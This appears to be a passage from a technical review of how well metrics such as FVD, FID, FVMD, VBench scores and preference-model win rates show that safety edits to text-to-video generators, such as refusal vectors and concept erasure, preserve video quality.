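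Lee and Kim used the method to explain content bias. They recreated Ge and colleagues' steady and flickering distortions on 2,048 clips of human actions. The main directions in which steady distortion moves the features form an "appearance band", and the main directions in which the added flicker moves them form a "flicker band". Lee and Kim measured what share of the distance between the real and flickering videos lies along each band. The table gives these shares for medium-severity motion blur, using the ten main directions of each band.

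| Features | Appearance band | Flicker band | Flicker band without the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 66% | 27% | 8% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 18% | 61% | 61% |

The two bands overlap, so the last column counts only the part of the flicker band at right angles to the appearance band. In I3D's features, most of the difference between a flickering video and a real one comes from damage that a steady video would also have. Flicker itself adds little movement, and appearance adds much more. This also explains why the percentages Ge and colleagues found depend so much on the test. As blur gets more severe, the appearance part grows faster than flicker's contribution, and the ratio of flickering to steady FVD falls from 1.41 to 1.07.

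The result is weaker for a real generator. Lee and Kim sampled 2,048 clips from ModelScope, a text-to-video model. With I3D features, the appearance band again accounted for about twice as much of the distance as the flicker band, 29% against 15%. With VideoMAE-v2, the two bands accounted for equal shares of about 10%. But even with I3D, the bands together accounted for less than 40% of the distance, so most of the difference between ModelScope's videos and real ones comes from something other than blur, warping or flicker as these tests define them.

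### Sign reversal

FID can get worse as individual images get better, which Lee and Kim call sign reversal. Their main example is the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, with captioned photographs from the COCO dataset as the reference. Raising the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50 reduces numerical error in each image and raises its score on ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, but it also worsens FID. Increasing the guidance scale, which makes images follow their prompts more closely, has the same effect.

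In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) ran the same sweep of steps against six reference sets. FID fell as quality rose, as it should, with two sets of face photographs. It rose with COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, which contain varied scenes, and stayed nearly flat with MJHQ-30K, a set of images chosen for their looks. Changing the feature network or replacing the Fréchet distance with an MMD score didn't remove the dependence on the reference set, so a substitute such as JEDi could have the same weakness.

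One reason is that a Fréchet distance measures variety as well as fidelity. Lee and Pak found that FID on the face sets followed precision, the degree to which each generated image resembles real ones. On the three broad sets, FID more closely followed recall, which is how much of the range of real images the generated ones cover. FID can therefore rise when images get better but less varied.

At 50 steps, FID against COCO was 14.6, and splitting it by direction showed that one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of it. Lee and Kim compared that direction with a list of photographic concepts and found that it runs from cluttered scenes to simple ones with a single subject. The same direction accounted for two thirds of the rise in FID. More steps made the images cleaner but also simpler, and therefore less like the cluttered scenes common in COCO.

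FID was accurate in this case because the images had become less like COCO, but that distance does not measure how good each image is.

### Why an unchanged distance is a poor pass mark

Lee and Kim point out that researchers routinely accept a faster sampling method if it matches or lowers FID, on the grounds that quality has been preserved. The tolerance rule for steering similarly uses the unsteered model's FVD as the standard.

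Their own sweep shows what can go wrong. Suppose a developer runs Stable Diffusion with 50 steps and wants to save time by using 15. With COCO as the reference, FID improves, so the rule accepts 15 steps although the images are worse by ImageReward. With MJHQ-30K, FID hardly changes and the rule accepts them again. With the face sets, FID gets worse and a strict rule rejects them. The change to the generator is the same each time, and the verdict depends on the choice of reference set. (The captions differ too, since each reference set comes with its own, but the average image drifted in a similar direction in all six comparisons.)

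A pass mark works only if damage reliably raises the distance. An unchanged distance could mean that nothing happened, that the features barely register the damage, or that another change offset the damage by bringing the videos closer to the reference. Such an offset could occur with steering, which changes the content of the videos as well as their quality. A rise is also ambiguous, since it could come from either change, as it could for the retrained image model of Kumar and colleagues. A directional split could help to explain the rise.

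The evidence for sign reversal comes from one image generator, and ImageReward is itself a proxy. Nobody has yet shown the same reversal for FVD across a range of steering strengths. The closest cases in video are the light blur that lowered FVD and the repetitive StyleGAN-V videos that scored better than the natural ones.

### Replacements and defences since 2025

Despite these findings, the 2018 method is still common. *Beyond Masks and Trajectories* (2026), on surgical videos, and *GeoSCope* (2026), on driving videos, both compute FVD with I3D. *GeoSCope* adds an "FVD slope", which measures how quickly FVD rises from one two-second chunk of a long video to the next. Because the slope is calculated from FVD, it can miss the same flaws. When Ge and colleagues ran DIGAN well past the length it was trained for, the videos developed periodic artefacts. FVD still fell from 155.6 for the opening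 frames to 141.8 for frames 128 to 144, so the slope would have indicated an improvement.

Some researchers have changed the network or the distance. *InstructAV2AV* (2026) keeps the Fréchet formula but uses VideoMAE features. *Ctrl-Crash* (2025), which generates car crashes, reports JEDi alongside FVD, and the benchmark *WorldArena* (2026) replaces FVD with a similar score that uses JEPA features and MMD.

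Other metrics measure motion directly. Fréchet Video Motion Distance (FVMD) tracks points through each video and compares their velocities and accelerations with those in real videos. *Learning Explicit Physical Parameter Control and Benchmarking for Video Generation* (2026) reports it alongside FVD because FVD is less sensitive to fine motion. In *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos*, Allen, Doersch and colleagues (2025) also track points, but they train a network called TRAJAN to compress and reconstruct the tracks of real videos. Motion unlike anything in real videos, such as fingers melting into one another, is hard to reconstruct, so the reconstruction error serves as a score.

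TRAJAN was much more sensitive than I3D features to distortions over time. On videos from ten open models, it predicted human ratings of realism and consistency as well as or better than a wide range of alternatives. It also scores each video individually, which FVD can't do, so a developer could count the videos that are both safe and acceptable in motion instead of comparing two averages. But while FVD gives too little weight to motion, TRAJAN ignores appearance by design, so an absurd object that moves smoothly scores well. A video with hardly any motion might also be easy to reconstruct, and TRAJAN would then fail to detect steering that slows everything down.

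The best recent defence of FVD is that its rankings are stable. *GEOPHYS* (2026) compares ways of picking the most physically plausible of several generated videos, and recomputes each score many times on random resamples of 198 test scenes. The error in FVD was well below the differences between methods, so their order was stable even with a sample far smaller than Luo and colleagues recommend. FVMD couldn't rank the methods at all, because its standard errors were 30 to 47 points and the best and worst methods differed by only 44. A score that is in principle more sensitive to motion may therefore be too noisy to choose between neighbouring strengths. However, resampling measures only random error, so the order FVD gives could still be wrong.

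FVD is also more reliable when the differences are large. *ShadowDancer* uses it to check that its good reconstruction scores don't come from dull, overcautious videos. Its FVD was roughly half that of a rival model on all three sets of videos tested, for example 318 against 556 on first-person combat. These gaps are well above the 50 points at which people began to agree with FVD in 2018. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work that found FVD more suitable for comparing variants of one architecture, as a steering sweep does, than for comparing different architectures.

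FVD's agreement with viewers is harder to defend. *MAD* (2026), which adapts a video model to driving scenes, reports FVD on 5,000 samples and observes that neither FVD nor FID strictly follows human preference for these scenes. That observation helps the paper's case, because the smaller version of its model scored a worse FVD (92.8) than the model it was adapted from (64.4). But 5,000 samples is enough by the standard of Luo and colleagues, so a shortage of videos is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

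## Does an unchanged FVD show that video quality was preserved?

Facchiano and colleagues presented their refusal-vector edit at ICLR 2026 as a way to remove unsafe content while preserving video quality. Much of their evidence on quality is that FVD hardly changes, and their tables are detailed enough to check how well this supports the claim.

### The experiment and its main result

Facchiano and colleagues made a separate edit for each category of unsafe content, using a refusal vector from five prompt pairs. They tested the generators Open-Sora and ZeroScope on prompts from the public collections T2VSafetyBench and SafeSora. GPT-4o judged whether the videos were unsafe. They measured quality with FVD and MM-Notox, a text-alignment score that gives the distance between a video's features and those of its prompt without the unsafe words. Lower is better on both.

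These are the unsafe rates for Open-Sora on T2VSafetyBench. "Sequential action risk" means danger that unfolds over time, such as someone opening a tiger's cage.

| Category | Unedited | Edited | Share of unsafe videos removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 74.9% | 5.3% | 93% |
| Public figures | 10.0% | 2.0% | 80% |
| Sequential action risk | 41.8% | 9.1% | 78% |
| Pornography | 44.7% | 13.4% | 70% |
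| Copyright and trademarks | 73.0% | 33.0% | 55% |
| Mean | 48.9% | 12.6% | 74% |

The edit removed about three quarters of the unsafe videos, and mean FVD went from 164.5 to 160.4, a slight improvement. To conclude from this that the edit preserved quality, a reader has to accept four things:

- The prompts and the real videos behind the FVD scores are the right ones for judging quality.
- FVD rises when this edit damages a video.
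- There are enough videos for a difference of a few points to mean something.
- An improvement in one respect isn't hiding a loss in another.

### The prompts and the reference videos

Facchiano and colleagues compute FVD on videos from the unsafe prompts, where the edit acts most strongly. This is a strength of the study because it avoids the usual mismatch of scoring safety on harmful prompts and quality on harmless ones.

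The effect of the reference videos is harder to judge. If they are ordinary clips of clothed people, an edit that puts clothes on naked people brings the generated videos closer to the reference, so FVD can fall even if quality drops slightly. If the reference clips contained nudity, the same edit would tend to raise FVD. For pornography, FVD fell from 169 to 151. Some of that fall could come from the change in what the videos show, and FVD doesn't measure this separately from quality.

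The first version of the paper, from 2025, used a different reference. Facchiano and colleagues measured the distance between the edited and unedited videos, which averaged 196, and compared it with a distance of 947 to pure noise. They concluded that the edit preserves the original context and meaning. But a badly damaged video can still be much closer to the original than noise is, so this comparison is weak evidence that quality was preserved.

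Scores on unsafe prompts also don't measure how the intervention affects videos from harmless prompts. Li and colleagues tested the refusal vector on harmless prompts to compare it with their own method, FADE. FVD rose 26%, from 147.3 to 184.9, and the average of five VBench scores fell from 84.97 to 79.89. All five fell, including smooth motion (98.5 to 93.3) and absence of flicker (98.5 to 93.2).

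That test was a demanding one for the refusal vector. Li and colleagues used another generator, Wan2.1, and erased many concepts at once, whereas the main experiment removes one category at a time. Their result shows that the method can damage harmless videos and that FVD can rise when it does, but not that a single edit to Open-Sora does as much damage.

### Whether FVD registers this kind of damage

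In the 2025 version, Facchiano and colleagues edited only the last three of Open-Sora's 19 "double blocks", the layers that combine text and video. When they extended the edit to the last six, the unsafe rate stayed low but the videos began to flicker and their colours drifted. They give no FVD for those videos, though it would have directly tested whether the score rises with the damage this edit causes.

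Earlier studies found that FVD gives too little weight to flicker, but most of that evidence concerns the standard version with I3D features. The 2025 version of the refusal-vector paper uses features from X-CLIP, a video model built on the image-and-text model CLIP. X-CLIP is trained to match videos with descriptions, which depends more on what a scene contains than on how steadily the frames follow one another, so it may have the same weakness. This is a guess, because no one has yet run the flicker tests on X-CLIP.

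Chen and Feng (2026), in *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models*, tested the refusal vector on Open-Sora 2 with VBench instead of FVD. On nudity prompts, aesthetic quality fell from 0.503 to 0.440 and image quality from 0.540 to 0.525. Motion smoothness and subject consistency rose slightly. Any damage was therefore in how the frames looked, which FVD should detect better than it detects flicker.

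The edit also removed much less in Chen and Feng's test. They sampled 16 frames from each video and counted the erasure as successful if fewer than four showed the concept. The edit succeeded in only 28% of the nudity videos. Overall quality, averaged over five concepts, fell only from 0.797 to 0.784, but they consider this small drop less meaningful because the edit so often left the concept in place.

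The results for single concepts support that caution. The edit succeeded in 92% of videos for Van Gogh's style, where overall quality fell by 0.038, the largest drop for any concept. For parachutes, it succeeded in 4% of videos, and quality rose by 0.008. An edit that barely changes the videos won't harm their quality much. The drop for Van Gogh isn't clear evidence of damage, though, since removing the painter's style may itself lower an aesthetic score.

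### A second test in which FVD rises

In an appendix, Facchiano and colleagues combine refusal vectors for several categories, using a subset of 100 prompts. They also give results for one vector at a time:

| Category | Unsafe rate, unedited | Unsafe rate, one vector | FVD, unedited | FVD, one vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 63.0% | 26.0% | 183.4 | 191.9 |
| Copyright | 69.0% | 41.0% | 201.8 | 214.7 |
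| Public figures | 33.0% | 1.0% | 212.9 | 233.7 |
| Sequential action risk | 45.5% | 14.5% | 220.5 | 273.4 |
| Gore | 87.0% | 13.0% | 236.4 | 230.3 |

FVD rises by 5% to 24% in four of the five categories. These include pornography and sequential action risk, but in the main table FVD fell for both (from 169 to 151 and from 182 to 172).

The edits may differ from those in the main experiment, so it would be wrong to treat this as a failed repeat. The appendix formula is the plain projection, without the smaller subspace used in the main test. It also allows a separate strength for each vector, and Facchiano and colleagues do not report these strengths. In four of the five categories, the edit removed a smaller share of the unsafe videos than in the main table.

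The prompts or conditions differ too. The unedited model's unsafe rate for pornography is 63.0% here and 44.7% in the main table. A random sample of 100 prompts would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. So the appendix doesn't prove that the main edit raises FVD, but it does show that a very similar edit can raise or lower FVD depending on the test. This makes a mean change of four points weak evidence.

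### How much the scores vary by themselves

The sequential action risk category probably has 55 prompts, because its unsafe rates in both tests are all multiples of 1/55. For example, the rates correspond to 23 and 25 unsafe videos for the unedited model, and 5 and 8 for the model with one vector. With 55 videos, variation can be estimated in at most 54 directions, but X-CLIP features have several hundred dimensions. Luo and colleagues found that standard FVD needs more than 4,000 videos for a stable score.

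The unedited model scored 182 in one test and 221 in the other. The edit can't explain this 39-point gap, since neither score involves it. If both tests used the same 55 prompts, the gap might come from different random seeds, reference videos or generation settings. It is almost four times the 10-point fall in the main table.

FVD also varies erratically when vectors are combined. On prompts about public figures, it was 234 with one vector, 217 with three, 266 with four and 240 with five. It's hard to see why adding vectors would improve the videos, then damage them, then improve them again. A simpler explanation is that FVD varies by some tens of points by chance. The falls of 18 and 10 points in the main table are no larger than that.

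Facchiano and colleagues could have measured this variation by generating the unedited videos twice with different seeds and comparing the two scores. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether the gap between 164.5 and 160.4 is larger than the variation between seeds, or whether a real worsening of ten points would have been detectable.

### Videos that moved without changing the distance

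Generated videos can change even when their distance to the real videos stays the same. FVD is a squared distance, so its square root behaves like an ordinary distance. For pornography, the unedited videos in the main table are 13.0 units from the real ones (the square root of 169), and the edited videos are 12.3 units away (the square root of 151). In the 2025 version, the FVD between the edited and unedited videos is 144, so they are 12.0 units apart, almost as far from each other as from the real videos.

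The three sets are therefore nearly equally far apart. The edit moved the videos almost as far as they originally were from the real videos, yet their distance from the real videos barely changed. For sequential action risk, the edit moved the videos even farther, by 16.9 units, but they were about 13 units from the reference both before and after the edit.

This calculation assumes that both versions of the paper used the same videos and features, which is likely but not certain, given that their mean unsafe rates agree. Small samples also inflate distances, so the true movement may be smaller. Much of the movement is intended, since a video of a clothed person should differ from one of a naked person, but FVD can't separate the intended change from damage to quality. A loss of sharpness could raise FVD while the removal of nudity lowered it by the same amount.

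Averaging across categories can also hide changes. If the mean of five categories fell by 4.1 points, their scores fell by about 20 points in total. Pornography and sequential action risk together fell by 28, so the other three must have risen by a combined 7 or 8. That rise is small, but a reader who saw only the mean would think there had been a general improvement.

The text-alignment score says little about whether video quality was preserved. In the 2025 version, MM-Notox fell by 2% to 5% in every category, so the edited videos matched the cleaned prompts slightly better. This is evidence that the edit removed what it was meant to remove, but a video that matches its prompt can still flicker.

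### A motion score that improved too much

Facchiano and colleagues also report FVMD, a Fréchet distance based on tracked motion. They say the edited model matches the unedited one on this metric in all five categories, and take this as a sign that motion stayed stable.

| Category | FVMD, unedited | FVMD, edited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 14,884 | 10,527 | −29% |
| Copyright | 11,601 | 7,408 | −36% |
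| Gore | 13,707 | 14,690 | +7% |
| Sequential action risk | 12,666 | 12,428 | −2% |
| Public figures | 11,756 | 11,048 | −6% |

Scores that fell by 29% and 36% do not match the baseline. Calling them a match makes sense only if any score at or below the baseline passes. That one-sided test would be fair for a claim that motion got no worse by this measure, but showing that the edit preserved motion would require a score that stayed close to the baseline, neither rising nor falling much.

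*Fréchet Video Motion Distance* (2024), which introduced the score, keeps FVD's formula and changes the features. In the version that *Forecasting Motion in the Wild* (2026) describes, larger movements count for more. A point that moves m pixels between frames gets the weight

w = ⌈log₂(min(m, 255) + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A movement of seven pixels counts as 3, a movement of three pixels as 2, and a still point as 0. If the unedited videos had more movement than real ones, an edit that slowed everything down would lower FVMD. If they had less, the same edit would raise it. A fall can therefore come from steadier motion or from less motion, and also from a change in what is moving.

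The copyright result is the strangest because this category has the largest change in motion, even though Facchiano and colleagues say that the edit changes logos and leaves the scene intact. Removing a car's badge, for example, shouldn't change how the car moves. Either the edit altered far more than logos and did not preserve the motion, or FVMD can vary by a third without any real change in motion and so can't show that the edit preserved it. They give no error bars that would help decide between these explanations.

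The scores show that the measured motion differed in at least two categories, but not that it got worse. Four of the five scores improved, and the rise for gore is small. Watching pairs of videos, or comparing the average speed of the tracked points before and after the edit, would give a better idea of what changed.

### Choosing λ = 1

Facchiano and colleagues did not use FVD to choose the intervention strength, λ. In the 2025 version, they plotted the unsafe rate against λ and found that it falls as λ rises, but they did not plot FVD against λ. They judged the damage to video quality from example frames.

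Starting from λ = 1 makes sense because the projection removes the unsafe component exactly at that value. But the FVD at λ = 1 only checks a setting that had already been chosen, so it doesn't show whether 0.7 would have been nearly as safe with less damage, or whether FVD would have stayed flat at 1.5 as well. A flat FVD at strengths where the example frames are plainly ruined would have shown that the metric doesn't detect this damage, while a rise there would have made the score at λ = 1 much more reassuring.

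Facchiano and colleagues also used the unsafe rate alone to choose the size of the subspace used in the projection. They settled on 100 dimensions, where the rate was lowest. They tried three values for the weight given to neutral prompts and got unsafe rates for pornography of 15.1%, 13.4% and 14.7%. The published figure is the lowest of the three. The differences are small, so that figure probably overstates the method's safety only slightly, if at all, but again there are no quality scores for the alternatives.

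### Damage that FVD did find

In the same paper, FVD is much more useful when the damage is large. On prompts about sequential action risk, FVD was 221 for the unedited model, 250 with four refusal vectors in the model, and 579 with all five. The fifth vector, apparently the one for gore, also reduced the number of unsafe videos in this category from 8 to 6 out of 55, so a developer who saw only the unsafe rate would have counted adding it as progress. Facchiano and colleagues point out the rise in FVD and suggest that motion over time is harder to preserve in such scenes.

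On copyright prompts, the same fifth vector cut the unsafe rate from 32% to 8%, while FVD rose only from 227 to 245. Reporting FVD by category was important here because it showed that adding the vector was a good trade-off for these prompts but a very bad one for another kind.

FVD also differed between the refusal vector and UCE, an older method for erasing concepts from image generators. UCE solves for model weights that redirect the unwanted concept while preserving the model's response to a list of harmless prompts. Facchiano and colleagues adapted it to ZeroScope by editing the model's prompt encoder. They tried lists of 13 and 60 harmless prompts, with four settings for how strongly to preserve them.

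| Edit | Unsafe rate | FVD | MM-Notox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 61.0 | 22.26 |
| Refusal vector | 9.1% | 63.5 | 22.62 |
| UCE, 13 prompts, weight 0.5 | 0% | 463.1 | 23.50 |
| UCE, 13 prompts, weight 1 | 8.9% | 103.3 | 23.43 |
| UCE, 13 prompts, weight 5 | 1.2% | 308.0 | 24.86 |
| UCE, 13 prompts, weight 30 | 2.4% | 310.0 | 24.13 |
| UCE, 60 prompts, weight 0.5 | 0% | 469.6 | 24.46 |
| UCE, 60 prompts, weight 1 | 0% | 486.8 | 23.65 |
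| UCE, 60 prompts, weight 5 | 2.4% | 407.2 | 23.67 |
| UCE, 60 prompts, weight 30 | 5.9% | 282.6 | 20.14 |

Choosing by safety alone would select one of the three UCE settings that produced no unsafe videos. Their FVD is around 460 to 490, about eight times that of the unedited model, and Facchiano and colleagues describe the quality of the two settings with 60 prompts as very poor. Almost any limit on FVD would reject all three. Chance variation of the size seen on Open-Sora is far too small to explain differences of 400 points.

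MM-Notox would have been a poor substitute. One UCE setting has the best MM-Notox score in the table, 20.14, ahead of both the refusal vector and the unedited model, even though its FVD is more than four times the unedited model's.

The fairest comparison is between the refusal vector and the best UCE setting, because their unsafe rates are almost the same (9.1% and 8.9%). FVD is 63.5 for the refusal vector and 103.3 for UCE. This is good evidence that the refusal vector did less damage than this version of UCE, and it is more persuasive than the small changes on Open-Sora. Still, the UCE scores vary so much between neighbouring weights that a finer search might have found a better setting.

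How UCE is adapted to video may also matter a good deal. When Li and colleagues applied both methods to Wan2.1, the FVD scores on harmless prompts were nearly equal, at 181.2 for UCE and 184.9 for the refusal vector. Neither method erased the target objects well on this model. A classifier's average score for those objects was 77.8% without any edit, 71.6% with UCE and 60.1% with the refusal vector.

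## Other image and video quality scores and the strengths they favour

Many erasure papers leave out FVD and score each video separately, with tests for steady motion, attractive frames or agreement with the prompt. These scores need no reference set, but each detects only some kinds of damage. The strength a developer chooses therefore depends heavily on which score they use to limit it.

### Why still videos score well

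VBench scores subject consistency by comparing features extracted from each frame. It scores motion smoothness by removing some frames, using a network to reconstruct them from the neighbouring frames, and measuring the error. A video that repeats a single frame gets a perfect score on both.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, point out that a method can raise these scores by suppressing motion. They add another VBench score, Dynamic Degree, which estimates how far things move between frames and gives the share of videos with real motion. The table shows their results for Open-Sora after several methods erased nudity. SAFREE removes the unwanted concept from the model's representation of the prompt, and VideoEraser also adjusts the predicted noise during generation. T2VUnlearning and EraseAnything++ train small additions to the model.

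| Method | Dynamic Degree | Motion smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.64 | 98.21 |
| SAFREE | 51.39 | 98.09 |
| Negative prompting | 48.61 | 97.86 |
| VideoEraser | 19.44 | 99.12 |
| T2VUnlearning | 44.72 | 98.05 |
| EraseAnything++ | 55.83 | 98.17 |

VideoEraser cut the share of moving videos by two thirds and had the best motion smoothness score in the table. Every method in the table would pass a rule that limited the drop in smoothness to just 0.5%.

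However, VideoEraser lowered subject consistency from 95.80 to 93.77. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to slow drift over the 129 frames. Their results therefore show that motion smoothness rewards stillness, but the argument that subject consistency does too is based on how that score works.

Dynamic Degree has the opposite weakness because it counts shaking as motion. A developer needs both scores to detect frozen and jittery videos.

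The setting a developer would pick depends on which score they use. EraseAnything++ trains with a tolerance, ε, that limits how much each training step may harm a set of concepts to be preserved. A larger ε permits stronger erasure. Fan and colleagues tried five values of ε on Open-Sora. VBench's Object Class test measures whether a video contains the object its prompt asked for.

| ε | Frames with nudity | Object Class | Dynamic Degree |
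|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 58.56% | 90.52 | 57.64 |
| 0 | 24.86% | 90.18 | 57.02 |
| 0.02 | 20.13% | 89.94 | 56.61 |
| 0.05 | 17.29% | 89.43 | 55.83 |
| 0.10 | 15.94% | 87.66 | 53.14 |
| 0.20 | 14.27% | 84.31 | 48.72 |

If the developer accepts a 5% loss in the quality score, they can set ε as high as 0.10 when measuring quality by Object Class, but only 0.05, the value Fan and colleagues use, when measuring it by Dynamic Degree. This difference is uncertain because a 5% loss of Dynamic Degree is 2.9 points, and chance alone could move the score by two or three points if it came from a few hundred videos.

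### Checking the claims about rival methods

Fan and colleagues say that VideoEraser tends to produce near-static clips and that T2VUnlearning erases too much, sometimes removing the whole person along with the nudity. Both methods compete with their own, so these claims need checking against other results.

In *VideoEraser*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge fidelity by an aesthetic score, a technical score and the Inception Score, which they use for diversity. None of these measures how much a video moves, so they can't show whether the first claim is true. Xu and colleagues say that when VideoEraser removes a celebrity, it changes only the face and preserves the motion and background. They tested five generators but not Open-Sora, so the stillness could come partly from how Fan and colleagues adapted the method.

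Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, ran VideoEraser on CogVideoX-2B with nudity prompts. Motion smoothness rose from 0.9918 to 0.9946, the highest score among the methods they compared. Less motion would produce such a rise, but they didn't measure the amount of motion, and a rise that small could have other causes.

The second claim has better support. In *T2VUnlearning*, Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025) erased one of ten kinds of object at a time from CogVideoX-2B and tested whether the model could still make the other nine. A classifier recognised those nine in 78.4% of frames before the edit and 54.0% afterwards. The ten include churches, golf balls and French horns, so the edit also made the model worse at producing objects very different from the erased one.

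T2VUnlearning's over-erasure depends on its strength, η, which sets how far training pushes the model's predictions away from the concept. The unedited HunyuanVideo, another generator, showed nudity in 78.1% of frames and scored 88.6 on Object Class. These figures were 12.7% and 87.0 at η = 3, and 1.2% and 73.5 at η = 7. Ye and colleagues chose 3 for this task, and a 10% limit on the drop in Object Class would also have ruled out 7. They used 7 throughout on CogVideoX, including in the test with ten objects. Fan and colleagues use example videos to support their claim that whole people disappear, which none of these figures measures.

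The comparison in *EraseAnything++* also seems to mix edits to two different generators. For object erasure, Fan and colleagues report that their method kept 76.5% accuracy on the other objects, against 54.0% for T2VUnlearning, and they label all the results as Open-Sora. But every figure except those for their own method, including those for the unedited model, matches to two decimal places what Ye and colleagues reported for CogVideoX-2B. Several of the nudity results match in the same way. The Dynamic Degree figures don't appear in Ye and colleagues' paper, so this problem doesn't undermine the finding about VideoEraser.

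Another weakness of subject consistency is that a steady video of the wrong thing scores well, because the metric measures whether the same thing stays on screen. On HunyuanVideo, Ye and colleagues found that SAFREE cut Object Class from 88.6 to 48.5 and produced people where the prompt asked for objects, but subject consistency fell only from 95.5 to 94.9.

### Sharp frames and attractive frames

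Two other common scores apply to single frames. Imaging quality comes from a network trained on people's ratings of photographs and mostly reflects faults such as blur and noise. Aesthetic quality comes from a network that predicts how attractive people would find a picture.

Aesthetic quality and imaging quality can both detect damage that motion smoothness misses. When Xie and colleagues used SAFREE to erase ten kinds of object from CogVideoX-2B, smoothness fell only from 0.977 to 0.976, but aesthetic quality fell from 0.510 to 0.440 and imaging quality from 0.551 to 0.452. A developer who allows a relative drop of at most 10% would accept SAFREE on smoothness and reject it on either of the other two scores. Some of the aesthetic loss may come from the change of subject.

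Smoothness can rise for one badly damaged set of videos and fall for another. T2VUnlearning completely removed both chain saws and garbage trucks, according to the classifier. The last column is the similarity between the video and its prompt.

| Erased object | Motion smoothness | Imaging quality | Similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain saw | 0.972 → 0.994 | 0.535 → 0.379 | 0.260 → 0.080 |
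| Garbage truck | 0.980 → 0.849 | 0.622 → 0.230 | 0.232 → 0.064 |

In both cases, imaging quality dropped sharply and the videos mostly stopped matching the prompt. A limit on smoothness would have rejected the garbage-truck edit but counted the chain-saw edit as an improvement.

Xie and colleagues also ran a small sweep of their own method, CLEAR, which shows how much the choice of score matters. CLEAR works on the text encoder, the part of the generator that reads the prompt. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into many separate features, to find those specific to the unwanted concept. It then subtracts them with strength γ. These are the results for nudity on Wan2.2:

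| γ | Frames with nudity | Imaging quality | Aesthetic quality | Similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unedited) | 67.3% | 0.691 | 0.555 | 0.231 |
| 8 | 28.4% | 0.694 | 0.548 | 0.194 |
| 10 | 11.1% | 0.693 | 0.555 | 0.175 |
| 12 | 3.2% | 0.684 | 0.499 | 0.093 |

Suppose the developer wants the safest setting that loses no more than 10% on the chosen score. If the score is imaging quality, the developer would choose a strength of 12, where it has fallen by only 1%. If the score is aesthetic quality, the developer would choose 10, because the loss at 12 is slightly over 10%. If the score is similarity to the prompt, no strength in the sweep qualifies, because it has already fallen by 16% at 8. Xie and colleagues chose 10 as the best trade-off.

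Imaging quality is the weakest guide of the three because it detects noise and blur but not how far the content has drifted from the prompt. At γ = 12, the videos have lost more than half their similarity to the prompt, but the frames are still sharp. On a set of prompts that hint at nudity without naming it, CLEAR raised imaging quality from 0.688 to 0.733 while similarity to the prompt fell from 0.222 to 0.123.

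### How CLIP similarity mixes success with damage

CLIP turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures how closely they point in the same direction. Xie and colleagues use ViCLIP, a version for video. The similarity falls when an edit removes nudity that the prompt asked for, and also when it loses other requested details, such as a beach, the lighting or the person. A limit on this score penalises both kinds of change, and a strict limit can rule out every edit that removes the nudity.

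The CLEAR sweep gives a rough way to tell the two apart. From γ = 0 to γ = 8, the share of frames with nudity falls by 38.9 points and similarity falls by 0.037, or about 0.001 per point. The rate is about the same from 8 to 10. From 10 to 12, the share falls by only 7.9 points while similarity falls by 0.082, or about 0.010 per point.

If removing nudity lowers ViCLIP similarity by about 0.001 per point, then removing all that was left at γ = 10 should have lowered similarity from 0.175 to about 0.164, but at γ = 12 it was 0.093. Most of the drop between those two strengths must come from losing other parts of the prompt, unless removing the last traces of nudity lowers similarity far more per point than removing the rest did. This calculation uses three strengths and one concept, so it is only suggestive, but a developer could repeat it on any sweep that records both scores.

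Another solution is to score the two parts of the prompt separately. For artistic styles, Xie and colleagues measure similarity to the style, which should fall, and similarity to the rest of the content, which should not. These are the changes on Wan2.2 when each method erased Van Gogh's style:

| Method | Similarity to style | Similarity to content |
|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | −45% | −39% |
| T2VUnlearning | −11% | −31% |
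| CLEAR | −55% | −10% |

A single similarity score for the whole prompt would make these differences harder to see. T2VUnlearning reduced the content score by nearly a third but left most of the style, so a fall in its overall score would mainly reflect damage to the content.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by measuring CLIP similarity on harmless captions, where any fall is unwanted. When Poppi and colleagues tested a range of strengths on Wan2.2, this score fell so little that any reasonable limit on the fall would have allowed the highest strength. Their results therefore don't show how strong the intervention must be before such a limit rules it out.

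### Preference models and the REINS win rates

A preference model learns from people's choices or ratings and predicts which of two videos they would prefer, or how highly they would rate one. It can register faults that no one has written a specific test for. Kundu and colleagues used one, VideoAlign, to test REINS. These are the steered videos' average win rates across models, where 50% is parity:

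| Prompts | Visual quality | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|
| SafeSora | 38.9% | 49.2% |
| SafeWatch-Bench | 47.4% | 61.9% |

Kundu and colleagues say that steering preserves video quality. The averages support this for motion, where steered videos matched unsteered ones on SafeSora and did better on SafeWatch-Bench, but not for visual quality on SafeSora, where the unsteered video won about 61% of the comparisons. For models that start from an image, the steered video won only 12% to 20%. With 500 prompts per model, a true win rate of 50% would rarely be measured as more than about four points higher or lower by chance.

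A win rate counts how often the steered video loses and ignores how badly. Suppose a share r of the steered videos are ruined and always lose, while the others are as good as before and win half the time. The win rate is then

(1 − r) / 2

A win rate of 38.9% could mean that 22% of the videos are ruined, and a win rate of 12% could mean that 76% are. But the same win rates could also come from a slight loss of sharpness in most of the videos, which viewers might hardly mind. Kundu and colleagues could distinguish these cases by publishing the spread of score differences, or by having people count the videos that are no longer watchable.

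A steered video can also lose a comparison without being damaged, because steering changes what the video shows and VideoAlign may give the original scene a higher score. The 61.9% for motion may also reflect the change of scene, since a calmer scene may be easier to animate well. Models that start from an image do much worse, possibly because steering has to counteract a picture that already contains the unsafe content.

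If a developer required a visual win rate of at least 45%, REINS's average would pass on the SafeWatch-Bench prompts but fail on the SafeSora prompts at the same strengths. The average would also hide large differences between models, such as the gap between the text and image versions of LTX-Video.

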